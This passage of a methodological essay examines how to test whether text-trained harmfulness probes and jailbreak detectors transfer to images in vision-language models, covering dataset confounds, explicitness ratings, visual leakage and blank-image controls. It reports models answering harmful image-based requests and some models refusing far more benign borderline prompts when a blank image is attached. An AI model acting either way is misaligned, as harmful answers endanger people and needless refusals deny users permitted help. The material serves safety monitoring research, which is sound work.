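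*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a similar result in real models. Its explicit and mild prompts were close together on an axis for general meaning but far apart on the one for refusal. Similarity can also depend on the model's competence. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) cites work by Shukor and Cord, who found that models tend to perform better on a task when the text and image representations within a prompt are more similar. Low similarity might therefore reflect a model that handles the image badly, even if the image and text have exactly the same meaning.

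Evidence that a pair matches has to come from outside the model under test. Xu and colleagues partly did this by comparing their pairs in CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. Similarities were higher in CLIP than in the hidden states of the vision-language models, which they took as a sign of poor alignment. CLIP does provide an independent check, but cosine similarities from two models aren't on the same scale, so the size of the difference means little. CLIP could also give a high score to a picture of a man holding a knife and a caption about a stabbing, because most of the content matches.

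A better check is to have people look at the image and the text separately and write down what each one shows or asks for, then have someone else compare their answers. For rendered text, a transcription is enough.

### Benign pairs and dataset identity

A test of transfer needs benign images as well as harmful ones. Taking the benign images from a different dataset is easy, but a classifier fitted to the mixture can then learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm, because datasets differ in many ways unrelated to harm. For example, one may contain holiday photographs and another generated pictures with captions underneath.

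*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector whose training data has this weakness. The detector is a small neural network trained on activations from Molmo-7B, a vision-language model. The harmful examples were 2,000 image-query pairs from JailBreakV-28K and 1,024 from VLSafe, and the benign examples were 517 pairs from MM-Vet v2, a general test of visual ability. No dataset supplied both classes, so the network could have separated them by learning to recognize MM-Vet v2 examples rather than harmless ones.

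The detector then reached an average accuracy of 95.44% on six image benchmarks, which Verma and colleagues present as collections of harmful queries. A detector that labeled everything "harmful" would score 100% on purely harmful material, so the false alarm rate on benign images from an unfamiliar source would be much more informative. The detector flagged only 0.40% of images containing harmful requests in base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. This is evidence that it doesn't simply flag everything that doesn't resemble MM-Vet v2, since it should then have flagged these images too.

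Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, fitted a detector to 414 benign samples from MM-Vet v2 and scored new inputs by their distance from those samples in LLaVA's activations. The detector separated the rest of MM-Vet v2 from three sets of jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.994. The same method reached 0.977 with features from FLAVA, a separate general-purpose model. Neither detector was fitted to any harmful inputs, so both could only measure how unfamiliar an input was.

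The problem becomes visible when unfamiliar benign data is added to the test. Hua and colleagues added new benign datasets, including questions about medical scans, to a test of JailDAM, an existing detector that also learns only from benign inputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71. It still caught about 95% of the jailbreaks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57% because it flagged benign inputs that were merely unfamiliar.

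Hua and colleagues responded by training on several harmful and several benign sources and testing on mostly different ones. Their best method reached 0.986 on LLaVA. This is much stronger evidence, but all the benign test images still come from VizWiz, and the harmful ones come from two other collections. Only the text part of the test includes datasets that supply both classes. The training method also explicitly groups samples by dataset, so it would be useful to know how well the detector works on harmful and benign images from the same source.

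Safe and unsafe images aren't always easy to tell apart when they come from different sources. Zou and colleagues took their unsafe images from MM-SafetyBench and their safe ones from LLaVA-Instruct, and a linear classifier trained on those images reached only about 65% accuracy. They also made versions of the safe material with text in the image, to match the unsafe material's formats. That may have removed the most obvious clue to the source, although the model and classifier also differed from those in the other study.

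A probe fitted only on text can't learn the source of an image, but the source can still distort its scores. Suppose harmful texts average 2 and benign texts −2, and that photographs score 1 point lower than equivalent text and generated pictures 3 points lower, whatever they show. With generated harmful pictures and benign photographs, the averages are −1 and −3, so the gap between the classes falls from 4 to 2. With harmful photographs and generated benign pictures, the averages are 1 and −5, so the gap grows to 6. The probe and model are the same in both cases, and both changes come from the image sources rather than from how the model represents harm.

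Using the same image for both classes removes this problem, but the prompts can still reveal the class. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) combined 198 images with one harmful and one benign prompt each. A probe given only the image must score 0.5, since every image appears once in each class. But a probe given the prompts with a plain gray image reached an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen3-VL-8B, higher than the 0.939 reached with the real images. Keeping only the 133 pairs without any of 80 hazard words didn't remove the problem, because the harmful and benign prompts also differed in phrasing and in what they referred to. The score shows that the model encodes the difference between the prompts, but not whether it uses the image.

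Li and colleagues do the reverse in the dataset they use to find safety-related neurons. They pair all 2,417 harmful images and 2,417 safe ones with the same neutral question, so the text can't distinguish the classes, but the images' source or style could still do so. The study's text data has a similar problem because its 900 harmful queries come from three safety datasets and its 900 safe ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

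*Compositional Unalignment* varies both parts. For each of its 167 pairs that are harmful only in combination, it adds a benign substitute for the image and one for the prompt. With H for the original and B for the substitute, and the image written first, this gives four combinations and an interaction:

ξ = h(H,H) − h(H,B) − h(B,H) + h(B,B)

Anything the original image adds to the activation regardless of the prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Anything the prompt adds regardless of the image cancels in the same way. This leaves the effect of the combination, without any constant contribution from the source or style of either part. The study also keeps all four versions of a case together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe can't score better because the same photograph was in its training data.

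The interaction can't help with images that are harmful in themselves, because their harm cancels along with their style. For those, the benign images have to come from the same source as the harmful ones. This is fairly easy with generated pictures, because the same generator can draw a burglar and a locksmith picking a lock from prompts that otherwise match. Rendered and split requests only need the same font, layout and sentence pattern in both classes. Photographs are harder, and may require searching the harmful dataset for harmless pictures or finding a second dataset that contains both kinds. If there are several such sources, AUROC should be calculated within each one before averaging, so that a difference between datasets can't count as a difference in harm.

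## Checking that images are as explicitly harmful as their text

An image and its paired text can share a topic, a source and a request but differ in explicitness, meaning how openly each one shows or states the harm. Images may therefore score lower simply because they contain less harm, even if the model recognises what they show and encodes harm the same way in images and text, and the probe reads that harm correctly.

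A probe may well transfer poorly from text to images because the images are less explicitly harmful than the text. A sentence can include the motive, the victim and the outcome, while a photograph shows one moment and leaves the viewer to infer the rest. If the images are less explicit, their average score should fall, the harmful and benign classes should move closer together, and AUROC should drop, more for fraud than for gore. A researcher could easily present these results as a failure of the model. Researchers can rule this explanation out only by having people rate how explicitly harmful the images and the texts are.

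### Ratings of generated images

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) describe how eight people rated 1,500 images from five open image generators. There were 250 images for each of five kinds of harmful prompt, and 250 for ordinary news captions. At least four of them rated each image's harm as none, mild, moderate or extreme. "Mild" meant that seeing the link to the harm took some interpretation, "moderate" that a reasonable viewer would recognise it, and "extreme" that the image was graphic enough to distress people. Anything rated mild or worse counted as harmful.

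The raters found the intended harm in 89.2% of the images for gore, 47.6% for sexual content, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. In every category except gore, most images didn't show the harm their prompts described. The raters judged over 96% of the images from news captions safe in each category, so they weren't finding harm indiscriminately.

The eight raters agreed closely on sexual content, violence and self-harm, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Kappa was about 0.6 for hate speech and stereotypes. All the raters had a Greek cultural background, so people elsewhere might rate those two categories differently.

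The choice of image generator strongly affected whether the images showed the intended harm. Raters found self-harm in 60% of the FLUX.1-dev images meant to show it, but in only 4% of the AbsoluteReality ones. Each figure is based on only about 50 images, but the gap is too wide to be noise. Two teams could use the same prompts, probe and vision-language model and still reach opposite conclusions about transfer because they used different image generators.

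Existing pictures found by search can have the same problem. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, listed 75 unsafe concepts and used CLIP to find the 50 closest matches for each in a collection of images already labelled unsafe. Three experts then checked whether each image clearly showed its concept. Only 1,567 of the 3,750 did, so an unsafe label and a close CLIP match don't guarantee that an image shows what the text describes.

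### Moderation tools as a substitute

Human rating is slow and unpleasant, so many teams will want to use a moderation tool instead. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested three such tools against their human ratings. The table gives recall, the percentage of images rated harmful by humans that each tool flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

| Tool | Violence | Sexual content | Self-harm | Hate speech | Stereotypes |
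|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.6 | 30.4 | 14.9 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 63.4 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 37.2 | 20.1 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 31.7 |

Some of the higher detection rates come from flagging almost any image. ShieldGemma caught 58.5% of the self-harm images, but only 9.4% of the images it flagged for self-harm showed it.

OpenAI's tool has the opposite fault. It missed 85% of self-harm images because most of their scores fell below its threshold, even though it ranked them very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. A team could recover many of these images by using a few hundred human-rated images to choose a lower threshold. A lower threshold won't fix the results for stereotypes, because all three tools ranked those images no better than chance.

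Keeping only the flagged images also skews the set. OpenAI's tool had a recall of 30.4% for sexual content, which rose to 44.4% when mild images no longer counted as harmful, so it was missing mild images more often than explicit ones. A set filtered this way would contain unusually explicit images, perhaps more explicit than their texts, and could hide a real gap between the modalities.

### How much dilution lowers AUROC

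The ratings can be used to calculate how much weak images alone could lower a probe's AUROC. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result.

Let p be the share of "harmful" images that really are harmful. Assume that the probe separates those from benign images with an AUROC of 0.95, as it does for text, and that the remaining images score just like benign ones. A random image from the harmful set is really harmful with probability p, and then has a 0.95 chance of outscoring a random benign one. Otherwise its chance is 0.5. The observed AUROC is the weighted average:

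AUROC = 0.95p + 0.5(1 − p)

The table applies this to the human ratings, once with mild images counted as harmful and once without.

| Category | Harmful, including mild | AUROC | Moderate or extreme only | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 0.88 |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 0.71 | 38.4% | 0.67 |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 0.71 | 27.6% | 0.62 |
| Stereotypes | 43.6% | 0.70 | 32.0% | 0.64 |
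| Self-harm | 34.5% | 0.66 | 22.9% | 0.60 |

Here the probe and the model work perfectly well on images and the geometry does not change, yet the AUROC is 0.66, which could be mistaken for a serious failure of transfer.

The weak point is the assumption that the remaining images score like benign ones. This is clearly wrong for self-harm, because the raters judged 71.9% of the images in that category to be violent, about twice as many as showed self-harm. A general harmfulness probe should score the violent images highly whether or not the injury is self-inflicted. Setting p to 0.719 gives an AUROC of 0.82. The 0.66 figure applies only to a probe that detects self-harm and ignores other violence.

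The assumption can also fail in other ways. A picture that fails to show the intended harm may still be disturbing enough to score above a benign image, which makes the true AUROC higher than the formula predicts. If the benign images are photographs and generated pictures score lower regardless of what they show, the true AUROC will be lower than predicted.

Solving the formula for the fraction of harmful images gives p = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.45. For dilution to account for an observed AUROC of 0.70, only 44% of the images could be harmful. If raters find harm in 80% of them, dilution would lower AUROC only to 0.86, and something else must explain the further drop to 0.70. A more direct test is to drop every image that the raters judged harmless and recompute AUROC, which should return to 0.95 if dilution was the whole problem. This test assumes that each image is either harmless or as explicitly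 harmful as its text. If every image is slightly less explicit than its text, there is nothing to drop, and only ratings of both the images and the text will reveal the difference.

### The same image with different wording

Explicitness can also move activations when the modality stays the same. The best evidence comes from *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (September 2026). In that study, explicit prompts were much further along the refusal axis than mild prompts about the same image, but the two were close on the axis for general meaning.

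Both versions contain the same image, so any effect it has regardless of the words cancels out in the comparison. The difference between the versions therefore comes from stating the harmful part openly, not from a modality offset or a failure to recognise the image.

Many transfer tests compare an openly harmful text with an image paired with a mild question, so they change both the modality and the wording. In a made-up example, a probe might give an explicit request a score of 2 as text alone, 1.5 with a relevant image attached, and −0.5 with the same image and a mild question. Adding the image accounts for 0.5 points of the 2.5-point drop and changing the wording accounts for the other 2, so attributing the whole drop to the image would overstate its effect.

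It is less certain how far this carries over to a harmfulness probe. The study read activations after the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that they tend to track the coming response rather than the harmfulness of the request. The score of a harmfulness probe read at the end of the instruction might change less. Explicit prompts also contain more alarming words, so the score of a probe that responds to vocabulary might change even more.

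The model's replies changed in the same direction. In a pilot experiment, 98.3% were safe when the harm was in the text, and 53.3% were safe when it was in the image.

### Recognising harm and judging it

Even an explicit image can score low, either because the model doesn't recognise what the image shows or because it recognises the content but doesn't treat it as harmful. Qu and colleagues measured these two causes separately in eight vision-language models, using their 1,567 checked images.

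One study tested whether models could identify the content of harmful images by asking what each image showed and offering four unsafe concepts to choose from. Five of the models were right 90% to 97% of the time. The study also tested whether the models classified the images as unsafe, using five questions such as whether the image was safe for viewing on social media. For comparison, it used the same questions with the concept described in words ("If an image shows...") and a blank image attached, so that both versions included a picture. The models classified 14% to 70% of the images as unsafe, compared with 81% to 95% of the named concepts. LLaVA-7B correctly identified 93% of the images but classified 37% of them as unsafe.

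It is premature to conclude that the models recognize what the images show without treating it as harmful, as they appear to, because there are problems on both sides of the comparison.

The recognition test was easy because it listed the correct answer alongside three options from other categories of harm. A model only had to tell sexual harassment from drug use, for example. The scores exclude about a third of all responses, which gave no usable option, often because the model refused. In one case Qu and colleagues describe, LLaVA-7B judged a picture of cyberbullying by the person and the laptop in it and ignored the words "You Loser". A list of options might well have drawn its attention to the insult.

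The named concepts were more explicit than the pictures. The phrase "sexual harassment" names the harm, while a photograph of it might show a man with his hand on a colleague's shoulder. The experts who accepted such a photograph knew which concept they were checking for, but the model had to judge it without being told the concept. Images of workplace harassment and sexual harassment were among those that models most often misjudged. So were images of conspiracy theories such as the flat Earth, which a model could reasonably call safe.

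The high scores for text may also come largely from the model reacting to the words themselves, whatever the context. When the question described an acceptable use, such as showing a Confederate flag in a historical documentary, LLaVA-7B still judged about 94% of the concepts unacceptable when they were named in text, compared with 74% when they were shown as images. A model that rejects a phrase in any context will classify nearly all the unsafe cases correctly, so a high score on those cases is weak evidence that it can tell acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

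The September 2026 study of wording also separated the two causes, without multiple choice, by examining 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B. Of these, 37% did not address the risky part of the input, and 63% addressed it without raising concern. For example, the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its components. The model may recognize a gun without mentioning it, so 37% probably overstates the rate of recognition failures. Recognition therefore seems to be the smaller problem, at least in this model.

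If a model accurately describes an image of a pipe bomb but the probe still gives the image a low score, perception isn't the problem, and it makes sense to ask where the information about harm has gone.

### When the question gives the harm away

The confounds discussed so far make transfer look worse than it is, but the text that accompanies an image can make it look better. If someone shows a picture of a pipe bomb and asks "How do I build this pipe bomb?", a text probe can give the input a high score without using the picture.

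In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this visual leakage. They define an unsafe image-text pair as leaking if a safety judge also finds the question unsafe without the image. They applied this definition to four benchmarks of harmful image-text pairs, using a safety classifier as the judge.

| Benchmark | Unsafe with image and question | Also unsafe from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
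| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| HarmBench (multimodal part) | 30.91% | 30.00% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

Almost none of the pairs needed the image to be judged harmful. The judge could count only the harm it noticed, and it rated nearly half of SafeBench as safe, so a judge with better vision might find more pairs where the image matters. But in the pairs it did flag, the text does leak the harm. All the harmful training examples for Verma and colleagues' detector came from two of these collections, JailbreakV and VLSafe, so the detector could have learned a good deal from the questions alone.

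The dilution formula shows how much leakage could affect a probe. Suppose a probe gets nothing from images, and let p now be the share of harmful pairs whose question reveals the harm. At p = 0.99 the AUROC is 0.95, the same as on text, so the probe appears to transfer perfectly. Leakage can also cancel dilution, so mild pictures with revealing questions could produce the result a researcher hoped for.

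A similar problem has occurred in safety training. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B for safety on text alone, and it responded safely to 96.4% of SafeBench and 99.6% of VLSafe, about as well as models trained on images. They then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-question pairs with the questions reworded to remove the harm. On VLSBench, the text-trained model responded safely only 14.0% of the time, up from 6.6% before training, while models trained on images reached as much as 35.5%. The text-trained model's apparent safety on images had mostly depended on harmful wording in the questions.

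When Qu and colleagues asked about an openly harmful use of each image, the share of images that LLaVA-7B judged unsafe rose from 37% to 95%, and the gap between images and named concepts shrank from 57 percentage points to 5.

It is hard to remove all signs of harm from the question. *Compositional Unalignment* gives its question-writing model a useful rule, a "text-only reader test", which requires the question to look harmless to someone who never sees the image. A word like "undetected" is enough to fail. The probe should be tested the same way, with a blank image attached to each question. If it ranks the harmful questions above the benign ones, their text still signals harm, even if they look innocent to a person.

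Benchmark images can be milder than the text they are compared with. Two standard detectors of explicit images flagged none of the images in VLSBench. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the harm should come from the combination of image and text. Such detectors mostly look for nudity and could easily miss a gun, but they also flagged nothing in the benchmark's erotic category, which makes up 15% of its pairs. A low probe score on images like these may therefore be correct.

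*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs images with questions so that each is mild on its own, and adds a text-only control in which Gemini merges the two into a single sentence. Twelve of 13 models responded safely less often with the image than with the merged sentence, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The other model responded safely 4.7 points more often with the image. These gaps are far smaller than those Qu and colleagues found between pictures and named concepts. Better matching should produce smaller gaps, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

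Even these gaps may be too large. If the image shows a rooftop and the question is about the quickest way down, the merged sentence has to mention jumping. Gemini has then combined the two and stated the result openly, so the control is more explicit than the original pair. Raters could check this by scoring the merged sentences on the same scale as the original pairs.

### A matching procedure

Images and text need to be rated on the same scale. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model. Its annotators labelled the image, the text and the combination in each of 8,187 pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe, and named the category of harm for anything that wasn't safe. Agreement was high overall (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But two annotators agreed only 54% of the time on pairs in which the image and text were each borderline but unsafe together,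 so such pairs need more raters.

*Safe-CLIP* (2023) asked people whether each generated text or image was unsafe and, separately, whether the unsafe text and image matched. Both questions are necessary because a text and an image can match in topic but differ in how harmful they are.

When ratings are used to match images with texts, each person should also rate only one half of any pair, without seeing the original prompt, the category or the probe score. Otherwise, someone who has just read a request about stabbing a neighbour will rate a picture of a knife as more harmful. Mixing images and texts in the same batch encourages raters to use one standard for both, whereas in separate batches they would tend to compare images with other images. Shorter sessions and the right to skip an item protect raters better here than blurring the images, which would hide what they are supposed to rate.

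Giakoumoglou and colleagues used four levels that can easily be adapted to text: no harm, harm that takes interpretation, harm that is clearly present, and harm in graphic or explicit detail. Their raters combined graphicness and intent in one score, but a matching study should ask about them separately, because a photograph of surgery is graphic but harmless and a polite request for a nerve agent recipe is harmful without being graphic. If a question accompanies the image, raters should score the question both alone and with the image.

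Researchers should next check that the model recognises the images by having it describe each one in its own words, since a list of options would give it too much help. This should happen in a separate run, because adding the question would change the activations that the probe reads. Someone then compares each description with what the raters saw. Refusals should be counted separately, because they don't show whether the model recognised the image. Images that the model fails to recognise should be reported as a separate group that measures perception, rather than dropped from the results.

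Researchers need to set the rules for excluding pairs before they compute any probe scores. Otherwise, they could easily decide that a low-scoring picture of a knife was never very harmful and exclude it, and each such exclusion would improve the apparent transfer. A reasonable set of rules might keep a pair only if at least four people rated each half, the average explicitness ratings differ by no more than half a point, and the accompanying question looks harmless by itself. Benign pairs need the same rules, and both halves must also have low ratings.

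Many pairs will fail this check. At the rates that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found, researchers would need to start with about 235 gore images to end up with 200 that show at least moderate harm of the intended kind, and about 870 self-harm images to end up with the same number. If every category started with the same number of images, gore would make up about 41% of those that remained and self-harm about 11%, so researchers should report results for each category as well as overall.

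Choosing images for their high ratings also favours those that the raters happened to overrate. A new group should therefore rate the selected pairs again. If they rate the images lower than the matching texts, the matching is incomplete, and the analysis has to account for the remaining difference, for example with a regression on rated severity.

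## Controlling for the presence of an image, token position and layer

A picture and a text that raters find equally explicit still reach the model in different forms. Suppose a photograph of a bomb and a written description of it are each followed by the same question. The photograph adds special tokens that mark an image, and hundreds or thousands of image tokens from an encoder that doesn't run for text. A photograph of a kitten would add them too. If the bomb photograph gets a low probe score, the cause could therefore be an effect that any image would have. The written description with a blank image attached is a better baseline than the description alone.

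Tokens that mean nothing to a reader can strongly affect a model's behavior. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 refused fell from 96% to 59%.

Many studies reword the request when they add an image. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, avoided this by keeping the openly harmful text and changing only the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding just a blank image raised the rate of harmful answers by 28 percentage points.

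A text-only baseline can be very misleading. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful questions paired with harmless images. The model answered unsafely 1.9% of the time with the question alone, 61.5% with the original image, 57.2% with a noisy version of it and 56.9% with a blank one. The blank image produced 92% of the increase seen with the original, so the content of the images had little effect.

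### The blank-canvas study

Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran the most careful test of an image's mere presence in *The Uncontrolled Variable* (September 2026). They sent models the same text with and without a plain white image. Every prompt in a condition got a byte-identical image file, so the image carried no information about any particular request.

They used three sets of 100 harmless prompts: neutral instructions, borderline prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful, and prompts on the same topics as a set of harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of four commercially hosted models refused, first without the image and then with it.

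| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

On borderline prompts, three of the four models refused far more often with the image. Refusal rates on neutral prompts barely changed except in Flash-Lite, so the image didn't simply increase refusals on all prompts.

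The borderline prompts happened to cover only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 prompts from all ten OR-Bench categories. The rises were slightly larger, at 35 to 52 points.

They used an exact McNemar test, which suits paired data because it uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If the image had no effect, about as many prompts should switch to refusal as away from it. In the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 borderline prompts switched to refusal and none switched back. They also collected responses for both conditions in the same run, because the models' answers varied even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Without any image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51%, 53% and 54% of the same prompts in three runs.

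An image adds tokens, so the longer prompt could have explained the result. The study tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B by repeating a neutral sentence in the text until it added about as many tokens as a blank image of a given size. The model refused 54% of the borderline prompts with nothing added.

| Tokens added | Refused with padded text | Refused with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
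| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

Length doesn't explain why the blank image raised refusals, because padding never raised them above the baseline. Mentioning an image isn't the main reason either, because attaching the blank image still raised refusals from 59% to 79% when both conditions had the same system message about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception: the blank image didn't affect its refusals, but a system message telling it to disregard any attached file raised them from 14% to 40% with nothing attached. Telling it only to respond to the text accounted for 10 of those 26 points. Wording that refers to an image should therefore be the same in every condition.

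Other open models responded differently to the blank image. Refusals of borderline prompts did not rise significantly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B or Pixtral-12B. On harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. No prompt changed from a harmful answer to a safe one in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Zhang and colleagues followed up on Qwen3-VL-8B because it had the largest effect of five open models. A model chosen that way often looks less extreme when tested again, but this one's effect stayed large, with rises of 32, 28 and 29 points in three separate runs. The length result still comes from one model, so it may not apply to others.

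### From refusals to activations

The blank-canvas study measured replies but not activations. A blank image could make a model more likely to refuse without changing how it represents harm, so a shift in probe scores can only be inferred. Running a text-trained probe on the same 100 prompts with and without the blank image would test this. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model to use because its weights are public and the blank image changes its refusals so much.

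In older models, Zou and colleagues attached a blank image to harmful requests and found that the requests' activations moved partly along the direction from harmful to benign text. They didn't test benign requests, so the result doesn't show whether those would have moved as far. If both had moved equally, the probe would need only a new threshold.

*VLM-GUARD* (2025) plots LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations for harmful and harmless queries in two dimensions. The two classes were mostly distinct without an image and overlapped with a blank image. This suggests that the classes move closer together, but they could still be easy to separate using the other few thousand dimensions. Comparing a fixed probe's AUROC with and without the blank image would settle the question.

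Wei and colleagues think the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. In their two-dimensional plot of the same model, one axis separated harmful inputs from benign ones and the other separated refused inputs from answered ones. If they are right, a blank image should lower a refusal probe's score much more than a harmfulness probe's. This explanation may be compatible with the shift Zou and colleagues found, because they read the last token of the prompt, where activations tend to track the coming response. Their harmful-to-benign direction therefore probably contains some refusal.

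Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which becomes less cautious when it receives a blank image. Qwen3-VL-8B becomes more cautious, and its activations could well move in the opposite direction. A correction estimated on one model might worsen another's scores, so each model needs its own blank-image control.

### Which token to read

A last-token activation mixes information from the image and the instruction. A harmfulness probe is usually better applied at the end of the instruction than at the end of the template, but only if the image comes before the instruction.

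*Mirage Probes* (2026) trains probes on three vision-language models in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. It describes image tokens that come before the user's question, so the question's last token can use them. If a template puts the image after the question, that token's activation will be identical for a picture of a bomb and a picture of a kitten. Swapping the picture and checking whether the activation changes would reveal this problem.

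Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, read the first token of the reply instead. That position suits their question of why models decline to answer when they can see the answer, but it is a poor place to measure the harmfulness of the input.

Averaging over all the tokens has a different problem. Kramár and colleagues define the score of a mean-pooled linear probe as the average of its scores on the n tokens:

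s = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

With a 20-token prompt and 256 image tokens, the image accounts for 256/276, or 93%, of the tokens being averaged. With 2,304 image tokens, it accounts for 99%. Both counts are realistic, since Qwen3-VL-8B turns a 512-by-512 image into 256 tokens and a 1536-by-1536 image into 2,304.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe gives harmful texts an average score of 2 and benign texts −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The AUROC is then 0.998. If the same blank image is placed before every text, the image tokens can't attend to the text after them, so they add the same amount to every score. The AUROC stays at 0.998, but the text now has only 7% of the weight in each score, so the gap between the classes falls from 4 to 0.29. This looks like a severe narrowing, even though no text token's score has changed.

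Photographs also add noise, because each one contributes a different amount to the score. If the average score of the image tokens varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5, for reasons unrelated to harm, the AUROC falls to 0.67. Harmful photographs might also contribute useful information, but a probe trained only on text tokens may not be able to detect it.

A simple fix is to average the image tokens and the text tokens separately and report both scores. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) averages their activations separately and weights each example equally so that large images don't dominate. *Mirage Probes* compares averages over the text of the reply, over the image tokens and the final special token, and over the image tokens and the reply. In the second average, the final token has a weight of only 1 in 257 if the image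 has 256 tokens.

Taking the highest-scoring token avoids dilution, which is why Kramár and colleagues use a version of it for long prompts. With images, though, thousands of extra tokens make an accidental high score more likely. Training and testing should also use the same token position and the same way of combining tokens. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token of text prompts always had a lower AUROC when scored by the maximum over all tokens.

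### Which layer to read

A 28-layer model allows 28 versions of the same probe, one per layer. If researchers run them all on the images and report only the best result, that result will be partly luck.

Reporting the layer with the highest test AUROC makes transfer look better than it is. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.70 at every layer, and the test has 50 harmful and 50 benign images. The standard error of each estimate is then about 0.05. If the errors at the 28 layers were independent, the best layer would show an AUROC of about 0.80 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller, but even the best of five independent layers would average 0.76.

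*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2025) describes a detector that picks its layers using a small set of safe and unsafe prompts, some with images. It keeps the range of layers that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones better than the final layer does. This is reasonable when the goal is detection, but in a study of transfer from text, it would let image labels influence a probe that is supposed to use no information from images.

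Researchers should instead choose the layer using text examples that are in neither the training set nor the final test. Reusing the test texts would inflate the text score and so exaggerate the gap. Another option is to apply a criterion like the U-Score, which the next section covers, to held-out neutral pairs, such as photographs of dogs and their captions. Kramár and colleagues simply used one layer from the middle of the model throughout.

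A layer chosen using text may be too early for images, which the model might take more layers to process. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal for indirect harmful requests peaked in later layers when the requests came with generated images than when they were purely text. Harmfulness may not follow the same pattern, but a text probe that fails on images at one layer may still work at another. Researchers can report the result at the chosen layer first, then the scores for text and images at every layer. If a later layer looks much better for images, they can test that layer on new images.

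Each model also needs its own choice of layer, because a layer number from a paper about another model is a poor guide. Gupta and Chakraborty projected activations onto a refusal direction at each layer and found that answered and declined questions were well separated in Qwen3-VL-8B, moderately separated in LLaVA-1.6 and largely overlapping in Phi-3-Vision.

### Four controls

Once the token position and layer are fixed, four controls show how much of a low image score comes from the mere presence of an image.

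1. Attach a blank image to the harmful texts. Any change in score comes from the image's presence, since the request is the same.
2. Attach the same blank image to the benign texts. If both classes move equally, the image has displaced the activations. If they move closer together, it has also made harm harder to read.
3. Replace the blank image with unrelated photographs. This adds ordinary visual content, which a blank image lacks.
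4. Remove the image and pad the text with neutral filler to the same number of tokens. This shows how much of the change comes from length.

The texts must make sense without a picture, because a question about "the man in the photograph" changes meaning when the photograph is blank. The filler must not mention images or files.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that the details of the blank image matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one of the same size, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 16 points more often with the largest white image than with the smallest. A blank image should therefore produce as many tokens as the photographs it stands in for, and it is worth trying several colours. (Centring on the average activation of randomly coloured images, discussed later, is a related correction.)

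The third control uses photographs, which the blank-canvas study did not test. Every photograph should appear with both a harmful and a benign text, or the choice of pictures could predict the class. Adding noise to the harmful pictures in steps may also help. When Wei and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, clearer pictures led to more harmful answers and moved activations further away from those of refused requests and towards those of answered ones. A picture's content can therefore have an effect beyond that of its presence, even when the text already states the harm.

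The table shows what the four controls might look like for one probe, using invented scores.

| Input | Harmful texts | Benign texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| With a blank image | 0.8 | −3.0 | 3.8 |
| With unrelated photographs | 0.3 | −2.7 | 3.0 |
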